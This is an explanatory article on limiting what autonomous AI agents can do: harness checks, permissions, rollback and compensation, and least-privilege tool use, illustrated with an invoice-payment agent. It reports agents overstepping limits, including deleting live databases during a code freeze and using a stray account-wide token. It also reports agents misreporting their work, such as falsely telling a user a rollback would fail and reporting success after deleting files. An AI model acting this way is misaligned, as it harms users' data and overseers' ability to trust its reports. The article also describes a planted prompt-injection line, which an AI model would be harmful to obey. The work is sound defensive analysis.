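# Limits on what autonomous AI agents may do, and responsibility for the harm they cause

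## From a model's output to an act in the world

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by acting on other systems. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software lets the model call tools, such as a mailbox or a payment service, returns the results to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. An agent's output can therefore delete a file or move money without a person acting on it first, whereas a chatbot's answer changes nothing outside the conversation until someone uses it.

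There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. By that definition, a model that only answers questions becomes an agent once someone connects it to a mailbox.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, though the median stayed near 45 seconds. New users let it work without approving individual steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, agents at the company completed on their own an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take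 a person two to four hours.

Letting software act in the world raises three questions. Should a safeguard limit the acts an agent can perform or the reasoning that leads to them? Why should an external effect, meaning a change outside the model and its working memory, matter more than a mistake that stays in the model's text? Who should be responsible for the harm an agent causes?

### The parts of an agent

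A small firm might use an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads the invoices from a mailbox and sends the payments through the bank's programming interface, a set of operations that other software can call over a network.

The model in this agent produces only text and can reach the bank only through the harness, the software around it. The harness assembles the text the model receives, carries out the operations specified in the model's output and enforces any limits the firm has set. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of how attackers can exploit agents, calls roughly this part the integration layer and stresses that the agent's operator controls it, whereas the model is a black box.

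The harness gives the model tools to read mail, look up past orders and payments, and make payments. Using these tools requires credentials, the passwords or digital keys by which the mail server and the bank recognise a request as the firm's. By checking a key, the bank can confirm that it is valid, but not why the payment was a good idea or whether a person or a model came up with it. The agent's environment is everything the tools can reach, from the mailbox to the suppliers' own accounts.

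Two agents can use the same model and still be able to do very different things. If a firm removes an agent's payment tool and the tool's access key, the same model can at most recommend a payment.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the firm's bookkeeper asks the agent to pay whatever falls due this week.

1. The model requests the new mail. The harness fetches it and adds it to the model's context, the text the model has available when it produces its next output. One email carries a paper supplier's invoice for €1,840.
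2. The model writes a plan: confirm that the firm ordered the paper, confirm that nobody has paid the invoice already, then pay. Intermediate text of this kind is the model's chain of thought. The lookups it mentions are further trips through the harness.
3. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names the payment operation and fills in the payee, account number, amount and reference. The payment so far consists of a few lines of text.
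4. The harness checks the request. It can test whether every field has the right form, whether the payee is on the firm's supplier list, and whether the amount is small enough to go through without the bookkeeper's consent. It then refuses the request, holds it, or forwards it with the firm's key.
5. The bank verifies the key, applies rules of its own, such as whether the account holds enough money, and makes the transfer. Now something outside the model has changed.
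6. The bank returns a confirmation. The harness adds it to the context, and the model turns to the next invoice or reports that it has finished.

Dehghantanha describes the general pattern as a loop in which the agent plans, chooses a tool, executes and updates the state, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

The return of the result can fail even when the payment succeeds. If the connection drops after the bank has paid and before the confirmation arrives, the agent's context contains a request without an answer, exactly as it would if the bank had never received the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within their bounds, discusses the same problem with a purchase, where a retry after a timeout can buy the item twice. Conventional software can prevent this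 by attaching the same identifier to every attempt, so that the receiving service recognises a repeat. An agent can unintentionally defeat this safeguard, because after a timeout it may make a new plan, split the sum in two or switch to another tool, and the new attempt no longer carries the old identifier.

### Where a safeguard can stand

Before the tool call in this chain, there is only text in the model's context, so a safeguard has to work by influencing the model's reasoning. The call produces a definite request, and a safeguard can then control whether the software allows it.

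A reasoning constraint is any attempt to shape or check what the model thinks, plans or intends. The firm could give the agent a standing instruction to ask the bookkeeper whenever a supplier's bank details have changed. The model's developer may have trained it to stop and ask when a task is ambiguous. A separate program that reads the chain of thought for signs of trouble is also a reasoning constraint, even though it runs outside the model, because it examines the model's reasoning.

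An action boundary is a limit on the effects an agent can have, and it is enforced outside the model. For example, a harness that rejects every payment to an account not on the supplier list will do so whatever the model concludes and however good its reasons look. Requiring a person to approve a payment is also an action boundary, provided the harness holds the payment until the person approves it.

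Dehghantanha emphasizes the action boundary. In terms of classical computer security, the model is an untrusted generator of code whose output needs validation before anything executes it, and operators must assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Anthropic treats a model's readiness to stop when uncertain as a safety property in its own right, one that complements permission systems and human oversight. The two positions are compatible, and the invoice shows why a firm might want both. The harness checks the payee, the account and the amount. All three can be in order even if the supplier has billed for paper that the firm sent back last week, and only something that has read the correspondence could notice the problem.

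### What an agent can do and what it may do

Checking a request requires some account of what the agent is allowed to do. Zhou and Zhang adapt the vocabulary for this from computer security to agents. They start with the principal, which is a user, agent or service that can hold authority and act on it.

| Term | Meaning | At the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | All the resources an agent may reach and all the effects it may produce | Reading the mailbox and the payment records; paying suppliers from one account |
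| Permission | A rule that allows a specific operation on a specific resource under stated conditions | Payments from the current account to listed suppliers, up to €2,000 each |
| Grant, or authorisation | The part of a user's own authority that the user delegates to the agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy | The bookkeeper's order to pay the invoices due this week |
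| Approval | An explicit yes from a person or designated reviewer that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant | The bookkeeper's consent to one payment of €6,000 |

A user cannot give an agent more authority than the user has. If a firm's policy bars its bookkeeper from paying invoices above €10,000 alone, the bookkeeper's instruction to an agent to pay one does not authorise the payment.

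None of these terms describes what a tool can do. The bank's payment operation accepts any account number in the country, and the interface may well offer standing orders and changes of address too. An agent that holds the key can use all of this, but the bookkeeper has authorised only a small part of it. An agent that pays an unlisted company has acted without authorisation, even if its key was valid and the payment went through.

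The gap arises partly because banks and mail services build their interfaces for many customers and many purposes. It can also arise when a firm translates its own rules into technical form. Zhou and Zhang give the case of a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to one recipient, Alice. The system records the rule correctly but issues a credential that grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the summary to anybody, although no single component has malfunctioned. In the invoice firm, the equivalent is a bank key that permits payments in general, with the supplier list stored where the bank doesn't check it. The list then protects the firm only as long as every payment request passes through the harness.

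Permission for one step in the chain also doesn't automatically extend to the next. An agent allowed to read an invoice is not necessarily allowed to share it. Suppose it can extract the figures on the firm's own computer or upload the document to an outside service that does it better. The supplier gets paid either way, but the upload discloses its prices to another company. The authority a task requires therefore depends on how the agent pursues the goal. For this reason, Zhou and Zhang apply their condition to the plan. If A(π) stands for the permissions that a plan π requires, and G for those available under the current grant, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the grant already includes every permission the plan needs. If it finds none, it can propose a wider grant, offer a more modest result or ask for clarification.

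### Instructions from strangers

An agent that reads email takes in text from people who have no authority over it. Prompt injection is text that someone puts in material an agent reads to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to read through emails and list payments. A paper supplier has added a line in small grey type under its email signature, telling any AI assistant that processes the message to end its report with a limerick about envelopes. If the agent follows that instruction, its report will include a limerick the bookkeeper did not ask for.

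This can work because the bookkeeper's task, the firm's standing instructions and the supplier's email all reach the model as text in the same context, and the model may treat a sentence from the email as one more instruction. Dehghantanha calls this the indirect form of injection, because the agent retrieves the attacker's words from a web page, email or document. In direct injection, the attacker addresses the agent through its own input. Filtering incoming text and marking it off clearly from instructions both help, but Dehghantanha considers neither reliable yet. The person who writes the line doesn't need a password or an account with the firm, only the ability to send it an email.

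The agent cannot simply ignore the email, because it has to read the invoice to pay it. Zhou and Zhang instead separate information from authority. A source may supply evidence for a choice that the grant already leaves open, but it cannot alter the grant. The agent can therefore take the amount owed and the due date from the supplier's invoice, but it must take the supplier's bank account from the firm's own list, even if the invoice gives a different one.

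### The parties behind an act

By the time €1,840 leaves the account, several people and companies have had a hand in it.

The developer trained the model and so shaped its general tendencies, such as how readily it follows a stray instruction. A vendor built the harness around the model and sold the two as an agent product. The developer and vendor may be the same company, as Anthropic is for Claude Code. The deployer, here the firm, is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it tools and credentials. The user, here the bookkeeper, sets the task. In a one-person business, the user is also the deployer. The tool providers, here the bank and the mail service, carry out the requests and decide how finely a customer can restrict a key.

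Third parties are those the act affects although they never agreed to the agent's use. If the agent pays the wrong account, the paper supplier goes without its money and may not have known that software was handling its invoices. An outsider who plants a prompt injection does not clearly fit any of these roles. Dehghantanha points out that such an attacker need not be a user of the system.

These parties control and see different parts of the chain. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group separate requests to its public interface into sessions of a single agent's work. It often cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders is real or simulated, and a customer may have a person review the agent's output later, which Anthropic cannot observe. The invoice firm can look up every payment in its bank statement but knows next to nothing about how the developer trained the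 model that asked for them.

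## How an error in the world differs from an error inside a model

An internal error is a mistake in what a model produces while working toward an action, such as a bad inference, a poor plan or a false belief. "Belief" here loosely means a claim that the model's later output relies on. An external error is an unwanted change outside the model, such as money in the wrong account or a missing file. Internal errors often cause external ones, but either can occur alone, as the invoice agent shows.

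| | No unwanted change outside the model | An unwanted change outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The agent checks the paper supplier's invoice and pays the €1,840 that the firm owes. | The agent takes the account number from the firm's supplier list, as it should. The paper business changed hands last week, nobody has updated the list, and the money goes to the former owner. |
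| **Faulty reasoning** | The agent overlooks last week's payment of the same invoice and orders another. The bank refuses because the account is short of funds. | The agent makes the same oversight, the account holds enough, and the bank pays the supplier twice. |

Better reasoning would not have prevented the payment to the former owner, because everything the agent could look up pointed to that account. The refused payment differs from the double payment only in the account's balance. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents hold back when they should, contains a similar trial. In a simulated environment, a model ordered a transfer of $5 million simply because the instruction included it, and the transfer failed only because the account held too little. The benchmark classes the result as accidental safety, and a check of the final balance alone would not have revealed the model's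 error.

Harm by omission does not fit the table well. If the agent wrongly concludes that someone has already paid an invoice, it leaves the bank account unchanged and the firm gets a late fee. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, counts such cases separately as missing effects.

### Three deletions of live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. That was false, and Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards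 announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) summarizes a case from the following February. An agent was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems, to move infrastructure for the data community DataTalks.Club. Terraform keeps a state file as its record of what exists. The agent ran Terraform's destroy command against an out-of-date state file, which deleted the live database on Amazon's cloud and its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

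The deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, is unusually well documented because its hosting provider, Railway, published its own account. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential mismatch while working in staging, the test copy of the company's system. In an unrelated file, it found a Railway access token that gave access to everything in the company's account. With one request, the agent deleted the volume, or storage unit, that held the live database and its backups.

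Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request had a valid token, so Railway's programming interface executed it, as it would have for any script. The interface deleted the data immediately, with no option to undo it, although the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same kind of deletion. Railway recovered the data, as PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, confirmed the following Monday, according to Euronews (2026). Deletions through the programming interface now also wait 48 hours, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026).

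When Crane's team asked the agent for an explanation, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging (Business Today, *It took 9 seconds*, 2026). A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, though this one fits the task the agent was working on.

In all three cases, as *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* points out, the agent's instructions did not stop it, and the data survived in a layer it could not reach. In 2026, however, the Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige* lost the finished edit of a whole season, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The producers moved the premiere from 22 November to some time in 2027. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blame an AI agent. The broadcaster blames human factors and a failed backup, but does not rule out the agent.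 The raw footage survived, so the crew can edit the season again.

We cannot estimate a failure rate from these cases, because owners publicise dramatic losses but have little reason to mention a file they restored from a backup.

### What changes when an error takes effect

A reader can ignore a wrong sentence, and a filter can remove it before anyone reads it. Nobody can filter out a deletion, an email or a payment that has already happened, so *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls agents' actions irreversible. This is too strong, since Lemkin's database was recovered. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, cites a more careful definition from automated planning, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it.

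Whether such a sequence exists depends on the surroundings as much as on the act. Before Railway's change, customers could undo the deletion of a volume if they made it through the dashboard, but not through the programming interface. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained this to a customer who wanted to recover data from a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its volume.

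External errors also affect people who had no part in the agent's work. A bad plan that stays in the context wastes some of the user's time. After the PocketOS deletion, car rental firms could not find bookings for customers at the counter, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Those customers had probably never heard of PocketOS or its coding agent.

Some external errors are discovered only when it is too late to limit the harm. In another trial from *AgentAbstain*, the instruction began with archiving one file and ended with deleting everything in the documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted the folder's contents without asking for confirmation, removed the archive it had just made, and reported success. A user who read only that report would have discovered the loss when they next needed a document. A misdirected payment can similarly go unnoticed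 for weeks until the unpaid supplier sends a reminder, and by then the recipient may have spent the money.

A false claim in a model's context misleads its next output, but a fresh lookup can correct it. A half-finished change in another system stays there until someone repairs it, and it can block the repair. Sah and colleagues interrupted operations midway to see what agents would do next. In one workflow, the interruption left a lock file in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and Git then rejected further attempts. In another, the database contained part of a new table that its catalogue did not show. Abdelwahab of Railway, a hosting provider that sees a good deal of agent traffic, adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and can make matters worse, though this is an impression and not a measurement.

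Finally, the damage depends very little on the size of the mistake. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes while he was away. He recovered them through Dropbox, which keeps copies of files online. At PocketOS, the mistake was one wrong assumption about which system a request would affect. In a written recommendation, it could have been corrected with a sentence, but because the agent had an account-wide token, the company lost its live data.

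### Leaked secrets and false advice

A leaked secret is an external error even if every file stays where it was, because somebody outside now has information they did not have before. If the invoice agent emails the paper supplier a list of its competitors' prices, neither restoring a backup nor any other later action can make the supplier forget them. The firm can sometimes make a leaked secret useless, for example by asking the bank to cancel an access key, but it cannot do this with prices or medical records.

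*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated weaknesses, lists a possible leak of this kind. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out a user's data. The user did not have to click on anything in the email, although Copilot retrieved it only while the user was working with Copilot. The registry classes this as a demonstrated capability and not as realised harm, because nobody had documented harm to a customer. That rule is sensible, but a lack of documented harm is less reassuring for leaks than for deletions, because owners soon notice a deleted database but may not notice that data has been copied when they still have the original.

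False advice is an internal error that becomes external when a person acts on it. Suppose the invoice agent can only recommend payments. It recommends paying an invoice that the firm has already paid, and the bookkeeper pays it again. The firm loses as much as if the agent had made the payment itself, but the bookkeeper had a chance to catch the mistake.

Replit's agent gave false advice of this sort when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. If he had believed it, he would have abandoned data that he could restore, and the loss would have become permanent without another tool call from the agent. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known then what he knew now. So a person who decides whether to act on an agent's advice makes a difference only if they have the time and the means to check it. For example, a bookkeeper who copies 400 recommended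 payments into the bank's website without opening an invoice provides almost no protection.

### An early attempt to measure side effects

Years before language models had payment tools, researchers tried to put a number on how much an act closes off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked at DeepMind on reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn to earn as much of a numerical reward as they can. Such an agent, if it earns reward only for crossing a room quickly, has no reason to walk around a vase that stands in its way. Listing everything it should leave intact would take forever. The researchers therefore subtracted a general penalty from the reward:

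r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s. The state s′ is the baseline, roughly the state the world would be in without the agent's interference. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets how heavily that deviation counts. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the reward, but the agent can still break eggs for an omelette, because it gets no reward without breaking them. A flat ban on irreversible acts would also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

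For d, they proposed relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x in S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching x. The formula gives the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. States that have become easier to reach do not offset the loss.

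Suppose a folder holds two files and has no backup. Each file is either present or gone, which makes four possible states. While both files exist, the agent can reach all four, so R is 1 for each. If it deletes one file, it can no longer reach the two states that contain that file, and d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it deletes both, it can reach only the empty folder, and d = 3/4 = 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, is 1 in both cases, so it adds no penalty for deleting the second file after the first. With a backup that the agent can restore, all four states remain reachable and d is 0.

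The baseline was just as hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one test environment, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the penalised agent takes it off the belt because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt puts it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step and projecting the two futures forward to capture delayed effects.

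They tested this only on gridworlds, which are small boards of squares, and did not claim a complete solution. In 2019 Turner and colleagues generalised the measure into attainable utility, which replaces reachable states with a set of goals and measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one. Relative reachability gives the loss of a tax record the same weight as the loss of a temporary file, and attainable utility helps with this problem. Neither measure transfers easily to an office, because nobody can list every state of a mailbox and a banking system. Newer work on language-model agents uses coarser categories instead. Sah and colleagues, for example, sort the effects of tools into reversible, compensatable and irreversible.

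### What two wrong payments a month cost

Suppose an invoice firm's agent makes 400 payments a month and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong. At €1,200 each, the damage from the two wrong payments is €2,400. If the agent only drafts payments and the bookkeeper catches the mistakes, the firm pays to rerun the agent on two invoices.

If the agent executes the payments, the firm has to ask for its money back. Suppose it recovers 60 per cent:

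400 × 0.005 × €1,200 × (1 − 0.6) = €960 a month

Now suppose that the firm holds every payment for 24 hours and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones in that time:

€960 × (1 − 0.8) = €192 a month

The firm saves €768 a month, although the agent reasons no better than before. To reach €192 through better reasoning alone, the firm would have to cut the agent's error rate from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. But the hold also delays the 398 correct payments by a day, and it catches errors only if somebody checks the queue. The calculation assumes that the errors that slip through are no harder to recover than the rest. This may be optimistic, since a fraudulent invoice that fools the checker probably comes from someone who will not return the money. The calculation also leaves out suppliers' losses while they wait for payment.

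Two wrong payments a month is only the average. If errors are independent, the firm will make none in about one month in seven.

The same arithmetic makes long tasks risky. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent. Halving the error rate per step only reduces this to 22 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and ignores correction. In practice, an agent that has misread its task will go wrong repeatedly, but an agent can also notice a slip and correct it. The estimate still explains why operators of long-running agents need to plan for recovery even when the error rate per step is low.

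### Rollback, compensation, delay and safe retries

Rollback restores a saved earlier state, or checkpoint. It suits things the operator controls completely, such as files and local databases. An agent has two states to restore, and *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) distinguishes correcting the agent's information from restoring its environment. If the firm restores its payment records but not the agent's context, the context will describe records that no longer exist. If it restores only the context, the agent may do the work twice. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both together and adds a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent does not repeat it.

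Rollback is dangerous for payments because the firm cannot restore the bank to an earlier state. Suppose the agent pays the paper supplier and then crashes, and the harness restores the checkpoint from just before the payment. The invoice is unpaid in the restored context, so the agent pays it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of where agents' errors arise and which controls address them, describes a security analysis that produced double payments in this way, as well as unauthorised forwarding of mail, across five agent frameworks. One remedy in the survey, ACRFence, logs irreversible effects outside the checkpoint and checks that log on every restoration. It protects only against effects that someone has marked as irreversible.

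When an action cannot be rolled back, another action may compensate for it. Database researchers described this pattern in 1987 and called it a saga. Each step of a long task has a compensating step that logically reverses it, and after a failure the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to groups of agents planning together. It stores the inputs, outputs, context and intermediate reasoning of every step, so the system can compensate for a step long afterwards, even if the agent that took it is no longer available.

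The compensating act for the mistaken €1,840 payment is a request for a refund. If the recipient agrees, the refund restores the balance, but the account will have been without the money in the meantime, and the bank statement will show two transfers where there should have been none. A compensating act is also a new external act, so it can fail or go wrong like any other.

Delayed execution postpones an action's effect, so the effect can be stopped in the meantime without anyone's cooperation. Railway's 48-hour delay and the invoice firm's 24-hour hold both work this way. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive operations slow and recoverable ones fast. Delay helps little when an action is urgent, and it protects only if the agent can't cause the same effect another way. At PocketOS, the dashboard had the delay, but the agent used the interface that lacked it.

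All of these techniques are older than AI agents, but few agent systems include them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of the works it classified reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### How well agents recover from a lost confirmation

Sah and colleagues measured how often agents repeat an operation after a lost confirmation. Their benchmark has 36 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and messaging, of which they kept 12 for the final test. They ran each trial twice with the same settings, once undisturbed and once with the confirmation lost after the remote service had carried out the operation. Their main measure is the probability that the agent completes the disturbed run correctly, given that it completed the undisturbed one.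 This keeps agents that can't do the task from being counted as agents that can't recover.

Across 2,880 pairs of runs, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, succeeded in 83.5 per cent of the undisturbed runs. They recovered 46.7 per cent of the cases they could handle. When the software retried after an error, 53.3 per cent of trials produced a duplicate effect. Two newer commercial models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered 21.1 per cent of the tasks it could do and produced duplicates in 65.6 per cent of trials, while GLM-5.2 recovered 21.9 per cent and produced duplicates in 51.3 per cent.

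The timing of the fault mattered a great deal. The researchers compared four methods on the commercial models, using four workflows with several parts: simple retries, attaching the same identifier to every attempt, keeping a local log of the agent's own calls, and checking the state of the remote system before trying again. The local log could not show whether the remote service had carried out a call.

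| Method | Fault before the change began | Fault midway through the change | Fault after the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Same identifier on every attempt | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Local log of the agent's calls | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

A retry is harmless before the change begins, and the method hardly matters. Almost nothing worked midway through the change. The checking method succeeded at that stage in only one of the four workflows, where a public status query showed that the new service was already running. In the other three, the agent either could not see the half-finished state or had no permitted way to repair it. The researchers added the checking method after the main study, so its figures deserve somewhat less weight.

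The identifiers had so little effect here because they work only if a service stores and compares them, and only 3 of the 12 workflows in the full test used a service that did. On those three, the small models recovered every time and produced no duplicates. When the researchers gave all 12 services this ability, the commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33.2 to 97.2 per cent, and duplicates disappeared.

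The services were simulated, with one fault per run, and 12 workflows are a narrow base even when repeated many times. Within those limits, the large improvement came from changing the services, not the models. Of the 762 tasks that the models could do, 21 still failed. In 17 of those, the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

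## Permissions, tool access and approval

Recovery from an error works only where the surrounding services support it, so a deployer has good reason to limit an agent's authority before anything goes wrong. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the main ideas for doing so, as design principles for computers that several people share. Least privilege gives every program and user only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every protected object. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless it is explicitly permitted, so anything nobody has thought of stays forbidden.

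### The confused deputy

A program can do harm with a privilege it needs if it uses that privilege on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept statistics. Its users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler wrote the output over the billing data.

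The user could not have overwritten the file directly, but the compiler could. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its licence, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Extra checks did not help much, because each new rule either made a secure program insecure or broke a working one. The condition for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

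Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

An agent that obeys a prompt injection is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a supplier with no access to a firm's bank account could email instructions to an agent that has access. If the agent's payment tool accepts any account number, the email could direct money to a new account. The harness could prevent this by giving the agent one payment ticket for each approved supplier, with the account number stored where the model cannot change it. An email could still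 persuade the agent to pay the wrong supplier, because the agent holds all the tickets at once.

### A program that chooses its own path

A compiler runs the same code every day, so someone can read the code and list the files it needs, whereas an agent works out its steps during the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody can write a policy that allows only this until the user has stated the task. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes, and by then the agent's context contains text from strangers that could mislead whatever program works out the new one. Clearing the context first is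 safer, but the agent loses what it has learned.

Complete mediation also becomes harder, because a check works only if the actions it examines have a clear meaning. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and rules about clicks do little to control payments. ceLLMate, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, therefore applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, where a payment is recognisable whichever button the agent pressed.

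A model used as the only check is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If it refuses a forbidden request 99 per cent of the time, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. An ordinary program that compares an account number with a list gives the same answer every time.

### Do agents choose the smaller tool?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable agents apply least privilege on their own, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones, any of which could do the job. The low-privilege tools sometimes failed with temporary errors such as a lost connection. The study counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent had not yet ruled out every sufficient tool with lower privileges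 than the one it chose.

Six of the 11 models made such a choice in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9 per cent, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. These choices became more common after failures. GPT-5.2 began with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after one low-privilege tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Some of these results are open to dispute, since a person might also turn to a high-privilege tool after two low-privilege ones had failed. The test counts this as a violation because a third low-privilege tool was still available.

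After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed specifically at these choices reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent. Written instructions helped less, especially once tools began to fail.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested a simpler remedy on the same scenarios with eight models. Stating each tool's privilege in its description reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, however, the main effect was to delay escalation until the agents had tried the standard tools. A deployer who leaves out the high-privilege tool does not have to rely on the model to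 avoid it.

### A policy for the invoice agent

The invoice firm's agent may pay only approved suppliers. It needs consent for any payment above €2,000 and may pay at most €10,000 a day in total. The harness checks each call against these conditions in order and stops at the first that applies.

| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The call is for any bank operation other than a payment | Deny |
| The payee is not on the approved list, or the account number differs from the one on the list | Deny |
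| The payment would bring the day's total above €10,000 | Deny |
| The amount is above €2,000 | Ask the bookkeeper |
| None of the above | Allow |

Suppose the agent has already paid out €5,000 today and now requests €1,840 for the paper supplier. The payee and account match the list, the day's total would be €6,840, and the amount is below €2,000, so the harness forwards the call. If the agent had copied a different account number from the email, the harness would deny the call and return the reason. If the invoice were for €2,340, the harness would hold the call until the bookkeeper approved or rejected it. The firm denies unlisted payees outright because a new supplier's bank details should be checked by phone, and an approval button would tempt the bookkeeper to skip that check.

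This policy limits the loss to €10,000 a day, no matter how badly the model reasons or who has written to it. If nobody notices a problem for five days, the loss could reach €50,000. The daily cap is necessary because the agent could otherwise avoid needing the bookkeeper's approval by splitting a €6,000 invoice into three payments of €2,000.

The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through the harness and the harness either handles calls one at a time or reserves the money before forwarding a call. If it does neither, two simultaneous requests for €900 could each pass the check when €9,000 has already been spent, bringing the total to €10,800.

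The cap also restricts ordinary business. The agent makes 400 payments over 20 working days each month, or 20 a day, which fit under the cap only if they average €500 or less. A firm with larger bills must set a higher cap and accept a larger possible loss.

The policy does not stop wrong payments to approved suppliers. The agent can still pay for paper that the firm has returned, pay an inflated bill for €1,900, or pay the same invoice twice. The harness could store invoice numbers and refuse to pay the same number twice, which would stop some double payments. The firm is more likely to recover the remaining wrong payments from these suppliers than from strangers, because it does regular business with them.

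### Rules on tool calls and arguments

A fixed policy suits an agent with one job. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a module for agents that do many. The module sits between the agent and its tools, checks every call against rules on the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's task and proposes changes as new information arrives.

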